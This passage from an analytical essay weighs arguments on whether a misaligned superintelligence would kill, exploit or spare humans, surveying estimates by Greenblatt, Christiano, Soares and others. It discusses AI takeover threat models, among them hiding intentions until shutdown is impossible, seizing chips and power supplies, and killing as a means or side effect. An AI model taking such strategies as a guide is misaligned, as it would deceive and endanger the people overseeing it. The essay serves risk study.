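*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), which is written for an AI to read, addresses that fear. Turchin argues that an attempt at mass killing would provoke resistance and so make people more likely to switch the AI off. The AI could remove that danger more safely by making itself indestructible. Until then, it could get what it wanted by selling people medicines and life extension.

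Most of his other reasons are ways people might be useful to an AI. He offers around 40 arguments in all, reasoning that many weak ones may add up to a strong one. An early AI could employ people in factories, since human bodies repair and reproduce themselves and run on little energy. People also carry information that would be easy to store and almost impossible to reconstruct. An AI that expected to meet alien AIs might study human history to learn what kinds of AI other civilisations tend to produce, or keep some people to trade. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation built to test how it treats its makers. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* makes a related argument that depends on the AI assigning a non-negligible probability to future observers such as aliens or simulators.

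Turchin's most general argument is that an AI that spares humanity can still kill everyone later, whereas extermination cannot be undone if the AI then discovers a use for people. The open letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* also appeals to the value of keeping this option open. Doing so would take little of an advanced AI's resources, because by Turchin's estimate a space habitat for everyone would use less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the solar system. It would be a greater burden for a young AI, which has fewer resources and more reason to fear people.

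These arguments justify less than they seem to. A reply to the letter, also titled *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, grants that some of them are good reasons to keep some people alive, but not nearly as many as are alive now. An AI that wanted people only for their information could keep records instead, which Turchin himself calculates would weigh a few milligrams. The arguments also leave it largely unclear how the survivors would live, and one reader of the original letter doubted that an AI persuaded by them would maintain lives worth living.

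Turchin puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1 per cent. He expects a superintelligence to reach the same conclusions without the message, but he hopes to influence a younger system before it makes an irreversible decision.

### Compromise while AIs are still weak

If AI power grows gradually, instead of jumping from harmless to unstoppable as in many accounts of AI takeover, there may be a long period in which AIs could earn a great deal but would lose a fight against everyone else, including other AIs. An AI that tried to seize power during that period would risk all it had. It could get richer with much less risk by working, owning property and making contracts. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to behave in roughly this way, campaigning for legal rights and then trading their labour for property within existing institutions.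 He expects people to gain from the trade.

On this view, an AI that could easily defeat people would have little to fear from them, so it would gain little safety from killing them. It might also have its own reasons to defend property rights, because newer AIs will overtake it as it overtook people, and a legal system that let the strong rob the obsolete would leave it exposed. This fits Tarsney's conclusion that the case for expecting power-seeking is weaker in a world of many strong actors.

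This is a good argument that compromise would benefit a misaligned AI for a while, but it is weaker as a forecast of what happens afterwards. An AI that obeys the law because it would lose a fight loses that reason once it would win, and until then it looks the same as an AI that is waiting for its chance. AIs could also keep property rights among themselves while taking them away from people. Human legal systems have often protected only some owners, and the protected owners did not always feel threatened by this.

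### When the land is worth more without the people

Every version of the argument so far depends on people giving the AI something it could not get more easily without them. In the village, the patient ruler collected 40 sacks a year and the villagers kept 60. Suppose the ruler acquires machines that can work the same fields but grow only 70 sacks a year, 10 of which go on upkeep. The ruler still ends up with 60 sacks a year instead of 40, because the villagers ate most of what they grew. With δ = 0.9, seizing this year's harvest and clearing the village is worth 640 sacks, compared with 400 for continuing to tax the villagers.

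In Thompson's notation, *s* is now greater than *T*. His inequality therefore fails for every δ below 1, so even a very patient ruler would not spare the villagers. Patience makes clearing the village more attractive, because a ruler with a long future places more value on the extra 20 sacks a year.

Thompson argues from comparative advantage that an AI would want human output. Even an AI that was better than people at mining zinc might have more valuable uses for its computing power, and would then gain by leaving the zinc to them. This is correct if keeping people uses up nothing the AI could use itself. But people use land, food and energy, so what they hand over has to be worth more than whatever the AI could produce with the same inputs. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues the extreme case, that an AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner would do that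 instead of trading with the person.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) formalizes the condition in a model where people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI produces at its full rate if people receive enough to sustain their work and institutions, and at only a fraction θ of that rate if they do not. θ therefore measures the AI's independence from people, ranging from 0, where it can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it does not need them.

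Human cooperation therefore adds 1 − θ of the AI's full output. An AI that does not care about people will give them at most that share of the resources. Let *x* be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can leave both sides better off only if 1 − θ is greater than both *x* and the share needed to keep people working. If both shares are 10 per cent, an AI that would lose 20 per cent of its output without people could keep them as well off as before and still gain, but an AI that would lose only 5 per cent could not.

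This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, because a more powerful AI's gains from working with people grow in proportion to what it can produce without them. People's second source of leverage is the damage they could do if bargaining failed. Mohseni measures that damage as a fraction of what the AI can produce, so a fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI's output grows.

Rival AIs help people less here than in Thompson's model. Competition among the AIs raises the share that people receive, but never above 1 − θ, because it can raise the price of human work but can't create a use for it. People also compete with one another. If several groups can supply the same input, the AI can bargain each of them down to what it would have had without a deal, so only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere have bargaining power.

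Competition may also favour the AIs that take the most. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, one that leaves people a tenth of its resources will lose ground to one that leaves them nothing, unless the second expects to lose at least a tenth of its resources to penalties. In Thompson's market for theft, people reward the more restrained AI by bringing their production to it, but this reward shrinks as their production becomes less useful.

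Mohseni mentions that most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that the remaining horses are there because some people like horses. An AI could keep people for the same reason, but that would be a partial success of alignment, and Thompson's argument was supposed to work even if the AI didn't care about people at all.

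### What a defender can answer

A defender can reply that AIs may need people for a long time. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that independence grows with capability. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages fall to the cost of the computing that could replace human work. If physical tasks need far more computing than mental ones, people could keep doing some essential physical work for a long time, and indefinitely if the supply of computing is limited. This would keep θ below 1, at least for an AI that relied on human-run infrastructure. But the modified model guarantees workers only some positive share of income, while Mohseni's condition requires a share large enough to cover what people use.

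The two papers also use different standards: Mohseni asks whether people would be as well off as before AI, while Thompson asks whether they would lose everything. A population that an AI taxes down to the minimum needed to keep it working is worse off than before but has not lost everything. Mohseni finds that an AI with enough bargaining power may pay people only this minimum while it still depends on them completely, which is close to Thompson's self-interested autocrat. The papers therefore largely agree about what would happen while the AI needs people, but they disagree about what would happen once it is fully independent. Using the lower standard does not help defend the view that such an AI would rule or trade. If people add nothing and can do no damage, an AI that wants ever more resources and does not care about people loses something on every unit it leaves them.

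Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI with no interest in human resources. It would have little reason to steal, and the danger would come from side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the worse the damage, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. They would still need something to pay with, though, and this AI does not rely on anything they supply. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing to an AI that takes nothing of theirs. But it could make them poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy, much as the machine economy outbid farmers in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

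A more promising answer is that a little care might go a long way. Mohseni derives a minimum for an AI that no longer needs people. Let α be the weight it puts on human welfare, with 1 − α on its own goal. Let κ be the amount of its goal it can achieve per unit of resources, and let *b* be human welfare before AI. Then α must be more than

κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*).

The value of this number depends on the units, so only its trend means much. If κ grows and *x* stays fixed, the minimum approaches 1, so the AI must care about almost nothing except people. But if technology lets people live well on less, *x* can fall as fast as κ rises, and the minimum stays the same. The minimum is also lower for an AI whose goal can be fully satisfied. Mohseni doubts that human needs can shrink without limit, since people will always require some land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can absorb any quantity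 of resources. Nobody knows which kind of goal a misaligned AI would have. Thompson set the weight on human welfare at zero to make his case as hard as possible. Once the AI is self-sufficient, a weight slightly above zero might protect people better than anything in his three extensions.

### Life under such a ruler

An AI that taxed people instead of killing them would still disempower them. They might be healthy and richer than their grandparents, but the AI would decide how much they kept, and they could neither replace it nor refuse its terms. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reports that researchers tend to think an AI takeover would be an ethical catastrophe, and finds this especially plausible if humanity loses control over its future, which it would in this case even though people survived.

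Mohseni adds control to the model as something people value alongside goods, and assumes that no quantity of goods makes up for losing all control. People are then worse off than before AI unless the AI cares about them enough to let them correct it. The more often they would correct it, the more it has to care. This holds even for an AI with a limited goal, so an AI that could feed everyone using few of its resources might still be unwilling to leave people as well off as they were before.

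Losing control also puts the material bargain at risk. An AI that still needs human labour has a reason to treat people tolerably, but that reason weakens as machines take over the work, and by then the people it rules may have no way to hold it to earlier terms. An AI whose power is growing also cannot easily make a credible promise to keep those terms, which is a commitment problem. Mohseni advises people to build mechanisms that bind AI to future terms, and to do so while they can still halt its development, because mechanisms built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

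## The view that a misaligned AI would kill without wanting deaths

Mohseni's advice to secure terms early assumes that people will have something to bargain with for a while. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a superintelligence would need anything from people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of AI for over 20 years. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone without wanting anyone to die.

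On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they describe the most likely outcome as an AI that consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some other goal. They do not mean the book's title as a claim of certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

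The fear has since spread well beyond MIRI. In September 2026, after Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill off humanity within a decade, Axios published a plain explainer titled *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

MIRI's *The Problem* gives three reasons to expect deaths. People could threaten the AI, especially by building a rival to it. Their bodies and surroundings contain matter and energy that the AI could use. The growth of its industry could also make the Earth unlivable. These reasons apply to AIs with different amounts of power, and people would have different ways to survive in each case.

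### Why the absence of hatred gives no protection

Yudkowsky's best-known sentence on the subject is that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but can use your atoms for something else. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders never think about. Soares made the same point about ants under skyscrapers when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

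An AI that is indifferent to people could kill them as a side effect of rebuilding the planet, without wanting them dead. People need breathable air, a steady supply of food and a narrow range of temperatures, and most large changes to the Earth would end those conditions. Most strangers who wish people no harm do leave them alone, but they also care a little about others, fear the police and could not change the climate if they tried. These restraints need not apply to an AI that is able to rebuild the planet.

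The argument also requires an AI that keeps wanting more. Greenberg asked why it wouldn't at some point decide it had enough. Soares replied that people who have had enough of their careers usually want more of something else, such as time with their families, and that most people would want much more if a genie offered it. He said that developers could build an AI with no ambition, but that it would not be profitable, and that they quickly train laziness out of chatbots.

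The point about profit is the strongest of these because it depends on what companies pay for, not on what minds in general are like. But companies pay for persistence at the tasks they set, and an AI could have plenty of that without wanting the whole planet, much as Thorstad could want money without robbing a bank.

### People as a threat

A misaligned AI might kill people because they could shut it down or build another AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considers the second danger more important. He grants that humanity alone "might not stand a chance against a superintelligence", but argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which might be able to compete with the first. MIRI expects that an AI would probably eliminate all its rivals permanently if it could do so easily.

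Shutdown matters mainly before an AI is able to kill everyone. Soares told Greenberg that people can still turn off a data centre, but that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know this and hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. If he is right, an AI able to kill everyone would already be impossible to shut down, and the main remaining threat to it would be a rival AI.

In this argument, killing is a means to safety. The AI would have all the safety it wanted if everyone survived but nobody could ever build another superintelligence, so the argument depends on whether the AI could get the same safety without killing people. In a footnote, Soares argues that killing people would be much easier than leaving "clever antagonists" alive and building monitoring that could catch every attempt to make a competitor, even as people tried to evade it.

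The table compares killing with two substitutes.

| Option | What the AI needs first | What could still go wrong for it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | A way to reach scattered people, and machines that run without human labour | Survivors fight back, or the AI later finds that it had a use for people |
| Disarm people by taking over the chips, data centres and power supplies that AI development needs | Lasting control of a few industries | People rebuild in secret, or learn to manage with much less computing |
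| Watch everyone permanently | Reliable monitoring wherever people live | One group evades it for long enough to build a rival |

Soares is right that surveillance has a disadvantage compared with extermination, which only has to succeed once. Surveillance has to work every day for as long as people exist, and the AI could lose everything from a single failure.

But he compares killing only with the most demanding substitute. Building a frontier AI currently takes advanced chips, large data centres and a lot of electricity, all of which are hard to hide. An AI that controlled them could ignore most of what people do. Anyone who tried to build another AI in secret would be competing with an opponent that owned nearly all the world's industry. This control would protect the AI less if people found ways to build powerful AI on much less hardware, and it would have to allow for that.

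To kill everyone, an AI would also have to find everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and that some would adapt. An AI that could find every survivor could probably also keep watch on them. It would have little need to find them all, because a few thousand people without electricity could not build a superintelligence for a very long time. The threat argument is therefore a better reason to expect the destruction of industrial civilisation, which would kill enormous numbers of people, than to expect extinction.

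A very powerful AI might need few resources even for permanent surveillance. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that several superintelligent AI guards for every living person would use little energy compared with human bodies. The guards would be copies of machinery the AI already used everywhere else. This seems a good answer to Soares's worry about clever antagonists if the AI is far ahead of everyone. An AI with a smaller lead could not rely on its guards in the same way, so the worry still applies to it.

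### People as matter and energy

The resource argument applies even if people pose no danger to the AI. Soares writes that the biosphere contains a lot of energy, which an AI could burn to achieve its goals sooner. Burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day, according to a figure he admits he hasn't checked for years. He answers the common objection that an AI could mine asteroids or use the sun instead by saying that it could do those things and burn the biosphere too. For an AI that cares nothing for people, the biosphere is worth burning if it yields more energy than it takes to harvest.

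By his own figure, however, the entire biosphere is worth about ten days of sunlight. Human bodies contain roughly one ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things, so their share is worth about a minute and a half. A system that could collect sunlight for billions of years would gain almost nothing from them.

Soares replies that early energy is worth more than late energy. A faster start would let an AI's probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe will otherwise carry out of range. Even without this, any gain greater than zero would be enough for an AI that gives people no weight at all.

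An AI would have more to gain from the sun than from the biosphere. It might surround the sun with energy collectors, called a Dyson sphere, and the Earth would then freeze unless the AI left a gap or supplied heat some other way. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce the energy the AI collects by about one part in 2.2 billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says that Arnault would refuse.

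This shows that someone may refuse to give up even a tiny share of what they have, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people are safe because the solar system is so large. But a billionaire who sends $77 to one stranger can expect thousands more to ask, while there is only one Earth. The stranger will also usually live without the money. A billionaire who knew that a single person would die without it might well send it, and that is closer to the choice the AI would face.

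Deaths from the loss of sunlight would be a side effect, since the AI would be no worse off if some people survived underground. Dismantling human bodies for their atoms is harder to classify, as is the harvesting economy in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. Either way, the AI must already be too powerful for people to resist. It could also keep people alive with few of its resources, by leaving the gap for sunlight or housing them in a space habitat of the kind Turchin describes.

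### An Earth too hot to live on

An AI might kill everyone by building too much too fast, even if it never needed human bodies or wanted the sunlight that falls on the Earth. MIRI argues that self-replicating machinery, directed by minds that think at superhuman speed, could grow exponentially and make the planet uninhabitable within a few months through its waste and heat.

Heat from an AI's industry could kill people even if the AI didn't want them dead. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Suppose an AI's industry starts at 20 terawatts, runs on fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet, and keeps doubling. After nine doublings, it would add more than 8 per cent to the heat the Earth gets from the sun, enough to warm the planet by at least several degrees.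 After between twelve and thirteen doublings, it would add as much heat as the sun does.

If the industry doubled every week, it would reach that point in about three months, which fits MIRI's estimate, but if it doubled every year, it would take over twelve years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions whether automated research would lead so quickly to construction on a vast scale. Slower growth would give people more time to notice, adapt or resist, but it would not save them by itself, because an indifferent AI would still pass the same point later.

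These deaths would be purely a side effect, since neither people's bodies nor their absence would serve the AI's goals. It could avoid killing people by building more slowly or by putting the industry that produces the most heat in space. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers the ruin of the climate more plausible and much more important than the Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by something like a month rather than a year. If industry grew as fast as he thinks MIRI expects, the delay might be only hours or days. Faster growth would therefore kill people sooner but also shorten the delay needed to spare them.

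A month's delay would matter more to an AI that had a rival. Christiano points out that if two AIs were at war over the solar system, a lead of a few days could win one of them a much larger share of everything, even though haste gains nothing for the AIs taken together. He thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Barnett and Thompson expect competition among AIs to protect people, but in Christiano's scenario the AIs are already fighting, so the delay from sparing people could put one of them behind.

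Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage too easily. A reader objected that his whole argument seems to assume one AI in charge of the world. Someone else replied that several AIs could agree to divide the universe among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations.

### Too weak to kill safely, or too strong to need to

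An AI has most reason to fear people while they can still hurt it, but if it killed them before it was self-sufficient, it might doom itself. AI Impacts, a research group, points out in a post that this would deter only an AI with long-term goals. But an AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that even AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. They would first have to make themselves safe from shutdown and build up their strength. By "defeat" he means that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so his argument leaves open what the AIs would do after winning. An AI whose only fear was a rival could contain people rather than kill them.

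A dominant AI, by contrast, could kill everyone with little risk or loss, but would gain almost no safety by doing so. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion. When killing people and sparing them both require so little, a tiny consideration can decide between them, and Soares and Yudkowsky think the value of the resources would lead the AI to kill people.

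The threat argument works best for an AI between these extremes, one that can keep its own machines running but isn't sure of beating the next superintelligence. It could survive without people but would still have something to fear from them. How long an AI would stay in that position is uncertain, but it might be only weeks if Soares is right that one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. His case would then depend more on the resource and habitat arguments than on the threat from people.

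If power grows more gradually, AIs could remain in that position for years. Christiano, who puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, thinks weak AIs might kill many people because they could find no other way to be sure that people were not a threat. He expects slower AI progress than Soares does, which makes the threat argument stronger on his view than on Soares's.

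### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people at all might kill them for resources, though he considers this less likely than deaths from conflict. He rejects Soares and Yudkowsky's confidence that an AI would have no such concern. He guesses that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, so even a very weak preference for keeping them alive would outweigh the gain from killing them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and even on treating fictional characters well. Christiano knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify being confident it won't care even this much.

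The same reasoning allows for weak preferences that are bad for people. Christiano mentions an AI that doesn't like humans very much and one that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. His argument is a reason to doubt that everyone would die, but it doesn't show that people would survive.

Soares replied that in his post he had described what an indifferent AI would do and had not tried to prove that an AI would be indifferent, though he believes it would be. In his view, making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

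He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They argue that an AI could have a slight preference involving people without wanting what is good for them. It might grant every human wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also alter people to suit its other preferences. Soares told Greenberg that people once had useful relationships with wolves and cared about them a little, and then bred them into dogs.

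Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Soares told Christiano he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But if it replaced people with an optimised facsimile, he would still say it had killed them. Most people would probably call that killing too. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, he and Yudkowsky allow that an AI might keep records of people or occasionally run emulations of them, but they "mostly expect" it just to kill everyone.

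But people survive in several of their other examples. An AI that holds people to the morality of the 2020s, for instance, takes away all their control over the future but leaves them alive. Their argument gives strong reasons to doubt that a slightly caring AI would produce a good world, but weaker reasons to think that it would leave nobody alive.

Concern for people might also take a form that is harder to get wrong. Another commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI shaped by human culture could learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave people alone because they were already there. It would have no plans for them that could go wrong, such as breeding them into something else, and it would not need a correct theory of human welfare. Nobody knows whether training produces this trait, or whether it would last if the system became far more powerful.

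Present chatbots are helpful most of the time, but that does not settle whether AIs care about people. Soares argues that developers would see helpful behaviour in training whether an AI cared about people or had strange aims that happened to overlap with theirs. He compares this to early humans, who ate fairly healthily while their options were limited and invented junk food once they could. His argument is a good reason not to infer deep kindness from helpful behaviour, but it is not evidence that AIs lack kindness, and Christiano's argument assumes only a very small amount.

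On another page of the book's website, *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the outcome of building a superintelligence is easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths end the same way. This argument is persuasive about who would win a conflict between people and a superintelligence, but less so about whether a victorious superintelligence would let people live, because that could depend on a preference too weak for anyone to detect beforehand.

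## Estimates of how many would die in an AI takeover

If Christiano is right, a very weak preference could decide whether an AI that has taken over lets people live. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, the expected death toll would be about half of all living people, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. The first figure is an average over outcomes that range from almost no deaths to the death of everyone.

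No AI has ever taken over, so these numbers are judgements that can't be checked against any record. Greenblatt describes his notes as "pretty low-effort" and the topic as very speculative. But he gives a number for most steps, so readers can see which steps matter.

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. It excludes AIs that gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals, which is the peaceful outcome Barnett expects. Greenblatt defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into effectively different people. He would therefore agree with Soares that many "optimised facsimiles" of humanity are not survivors, but he still thinks extinction is less likely than not.

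### Adding up three causes

Greenblatt considers three causes of death, which roughly match killing as a side effect, as a means and as an end. The AIs' industry could make the Earth unlivable, the AIs could kill people to win or keep power, or they could want people dead or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. The match is only rough because, for example, an AI that rewired every brain to approve of it would fall under the third cause but would want the approval rather than the deaths.

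He starts from the premise that industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent this. He thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight reason. He first puts the chance that a slight reason would not be enough at 20 per cent, then lowers it to about 15 per cent because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would care a good deal more. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives about a 72 per cent chance that people are protected, which he raises a little because some AIs may not want rapid growth. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

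| Cause | Role of the killing | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | Side effect | 15% |
| Winning or keeping power | Means | About 4% (5% of the 85% of cases in which industrial expansion does not kill everyone) |
| An active wish to kill people or transform them | Mostly an end | 4% |
| Total | | About 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25% |

The side effect accounts for about two thirds of the total, so on these numbers an AI that wiped out humanity would most likely have done so without wanting the deaths or needing them to achieve its goals.

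Killing as a means adds little to the risk of extinction but a lot to the expected number of deaths. If industrial expansion does not kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill 25 per cent of people on average. That comes to about 21 per cent of humanity across all cases, compared with about 30 per cent for industrial expansion. This makes sense because an AI that kills to weaken its opponents can stop once they are weak, whereas people would keep dying on an overheated planet.

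Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill about half of all people on average. He puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent, which contributes 25 percentage points to that average. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he thinks about 35 per cent of people die, which adds 26 points. He doesn't show where the 35 per cent comes from, but his other figures lead to nearly the same number. Where they do not cause extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average, the takeover itself about 21 per cent, and an active wish to kill perhaps 3 per cent. If these are independent, about 36 per cent of people die.

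### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt's case for human survival depends on an AI having to give up very little to spare people. Like Christiano, he expects the main loss to come from a short delay, probably of less than a month, and he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use.

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he describes how an AI might keep people alive. It could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters for everyone, pause to move people into them, and then resume building. Keeping the Earth livable would probably delay it longer, though he still expects the loss to be around a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might take only a trillionth. An AI that cared slightly about people might therefore save them and still boil the oceans.

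Once people were in shelters, keeping them alive would take very little energy. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that all living human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in a million billion of the sun's output. As with Arnault's $77, such a small requirement helps only if the AI wants to spare people. Greenblatt agrees, so his estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent.

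One reader of the notes objected that an AI could care slightly about people and still use none of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1 per cent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with people in it, other things being equal, but always find something it would rather do with a billionth of the reachable universe, which might be a whole galaxy with a hundred billion suns.

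Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, a willingness to spend a billionth of whatever one has, however much that is. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This is a fair answer, but it makes the 85 per cent harder to defend. A faint liking for people would be enough only if the AI would still spare them when killing them would get it something it wants more, and it's unclear how often training would produce a liking of that kind.

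Much of the 85 per cent depends on trade rather than the AI's own values. In a later comment on the notes, Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would care enough to spare people for their own reasons at about 35 per cent. An AI might also expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping its makers alive. Or it might engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 75 per cent chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to spare people, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

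If the two reasons were independent, they would give an 84 per cent chance of at least one, almost exactly his original figure. But he accepts that they are correlated, and the conditions attached to the 75 per cent could easily fail. Without trade, only the 35 per cent is left, and the same arithmetic gives about a 70 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, instead of about 25 per cent.

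The fairly hopeful figure therefore relies heavily on trade with hypothetical buyers. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares allows that an AI might store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but says one of the main arguments for acausal cooperation has seemed like "mumbojumbo" each time he has looked at it. A reader of Greenblatt's notes added that some buyers might want a frozen copy of humanity, or a pleasant zoo, rather than people living as they choose. Another reader, on Redwood Research's site, put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, even counting trade as a reason to care. If that chance is 12 per cent, the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people rises to about 90 per cent.

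### When a slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt's estimate of 15 or 20 per cent for failure covers AIs that care slightly about people but let them die anyway. One reason is impatience. If an AI valued everything 1 per cent less for each month of waiting, a month's delay to keep people alive would lose it ten million times as much as giving up a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a conquest that takes years, and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

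Competition could have the same effect on perfectly patient AIs if, as in Christiano's war scenario, none of them can risk falling behind. An AI that wants to spare humans might also never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when they sincerely hold them and acting on them would take little effort. Greenblatt thinks AIs might do better during an enormous building programme, and considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

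A slight concern for people does even less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Suppose that killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent. Sparing them would reduce its expected gain by about 1 per cent, so even an AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources for people would kill them. Only an AI that had human survival as one of its main aims would accept the extra risk. Like Christiano, Greenblatt therefore expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker.

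Killing might not help, though. Greenblatt suggests that an AI that killed fewer people could keep some human allies for a while. In the comments on the notes, he adds that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing early on could provoke a stronger response from people, when the AI could otherwise build up control gradually. Readers replied that coup leaders want people to rule over and AIs would not. Greenblatt answered that rulers of some countries that live on mineral wealth also need very few citizens. A reader countered that such a ruler still has to sell the minerals, and mass murder brings sanctions. I think the readers are right that coups are little evidence of what AIs would do, but the point about provoking a response doesn't depend on the comparison.

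The number of rogue AIs matters too. Greenblatt argues that with many different ones, it becomes more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. As an invented example, if 20 rogue AIs each had an independent 5 per cent chance of benefiting, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. The chance would be lower for 20 copies of one model in similar circumstances, because they would hardly be independent. The arithmetic is the same as for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, except that the AIs need only be in a rare situation where mass death benefits them, rather than have a rare wish for it as an end in itself. More rogue AIs would probably also mean more failed attempts to seize power, which could themselves kill many people.

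One reader of the notes thought the number of AIs mattered much less than the power of the leading one, because almost any misaligned AI that still had to worry about people would gain from killing them. If so, one such AI would be enough. Greenblatt's point depends only on the weaker assumption that some rogue AIs would gain from killing people and others would not.

The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful about a world with many AIs. Commenting on Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he argues that some people would survive if even a tiny fraction of AIs cared a tiny amount about keeping them alive. The AIs might keep people alive out of concern or nostalgia, to honour promises made to human allies, or to run experiments on them. This works if AIs respect one another's property, because one can then set aside a habitat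 that the others will leave alone. It does not work while they are fighting, or if one AI has already decided to kill everyone, which it may be able to do even if the others try to stop it.

### Why the estimates differ

Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at 50 per cent, whereas Greenblatt estimates that half of humanity would die on average. Christiano also gives more weight to conflict between AIs. In Greenblatt's calculation, a race between AIs is only one of the reasons an AI's slight concern for humans might fail to protect them. If giving war more weight, as Christiano does, raised the chance of that failure from 15 to 50 per cent, the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people would rise to nearly 60 per cent.

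John-Clark Levin gives the highest of these estimates in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong. He expects 89 per cent of people to die if there is a takeover. He thinks superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or practically everyone. He argues that people would fight if they saw that industry was about to boil the oceans, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. On this account, the AI would at first kill people as a side effect of industry, and later as a means of protecting itself from them.

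Levin compares the death toll of an AI takeover to that of airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the passengers. But a takeover wouldn't affect people around the world as uniformly as a crash affects passengers on one plane. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population. Levin's argument about resistance is better, although it applies mainly before the AIs have won. Greenblatt assumes that the AIs already hold effectively all power, and an AI in that position could put people in shelters even if they resisted.

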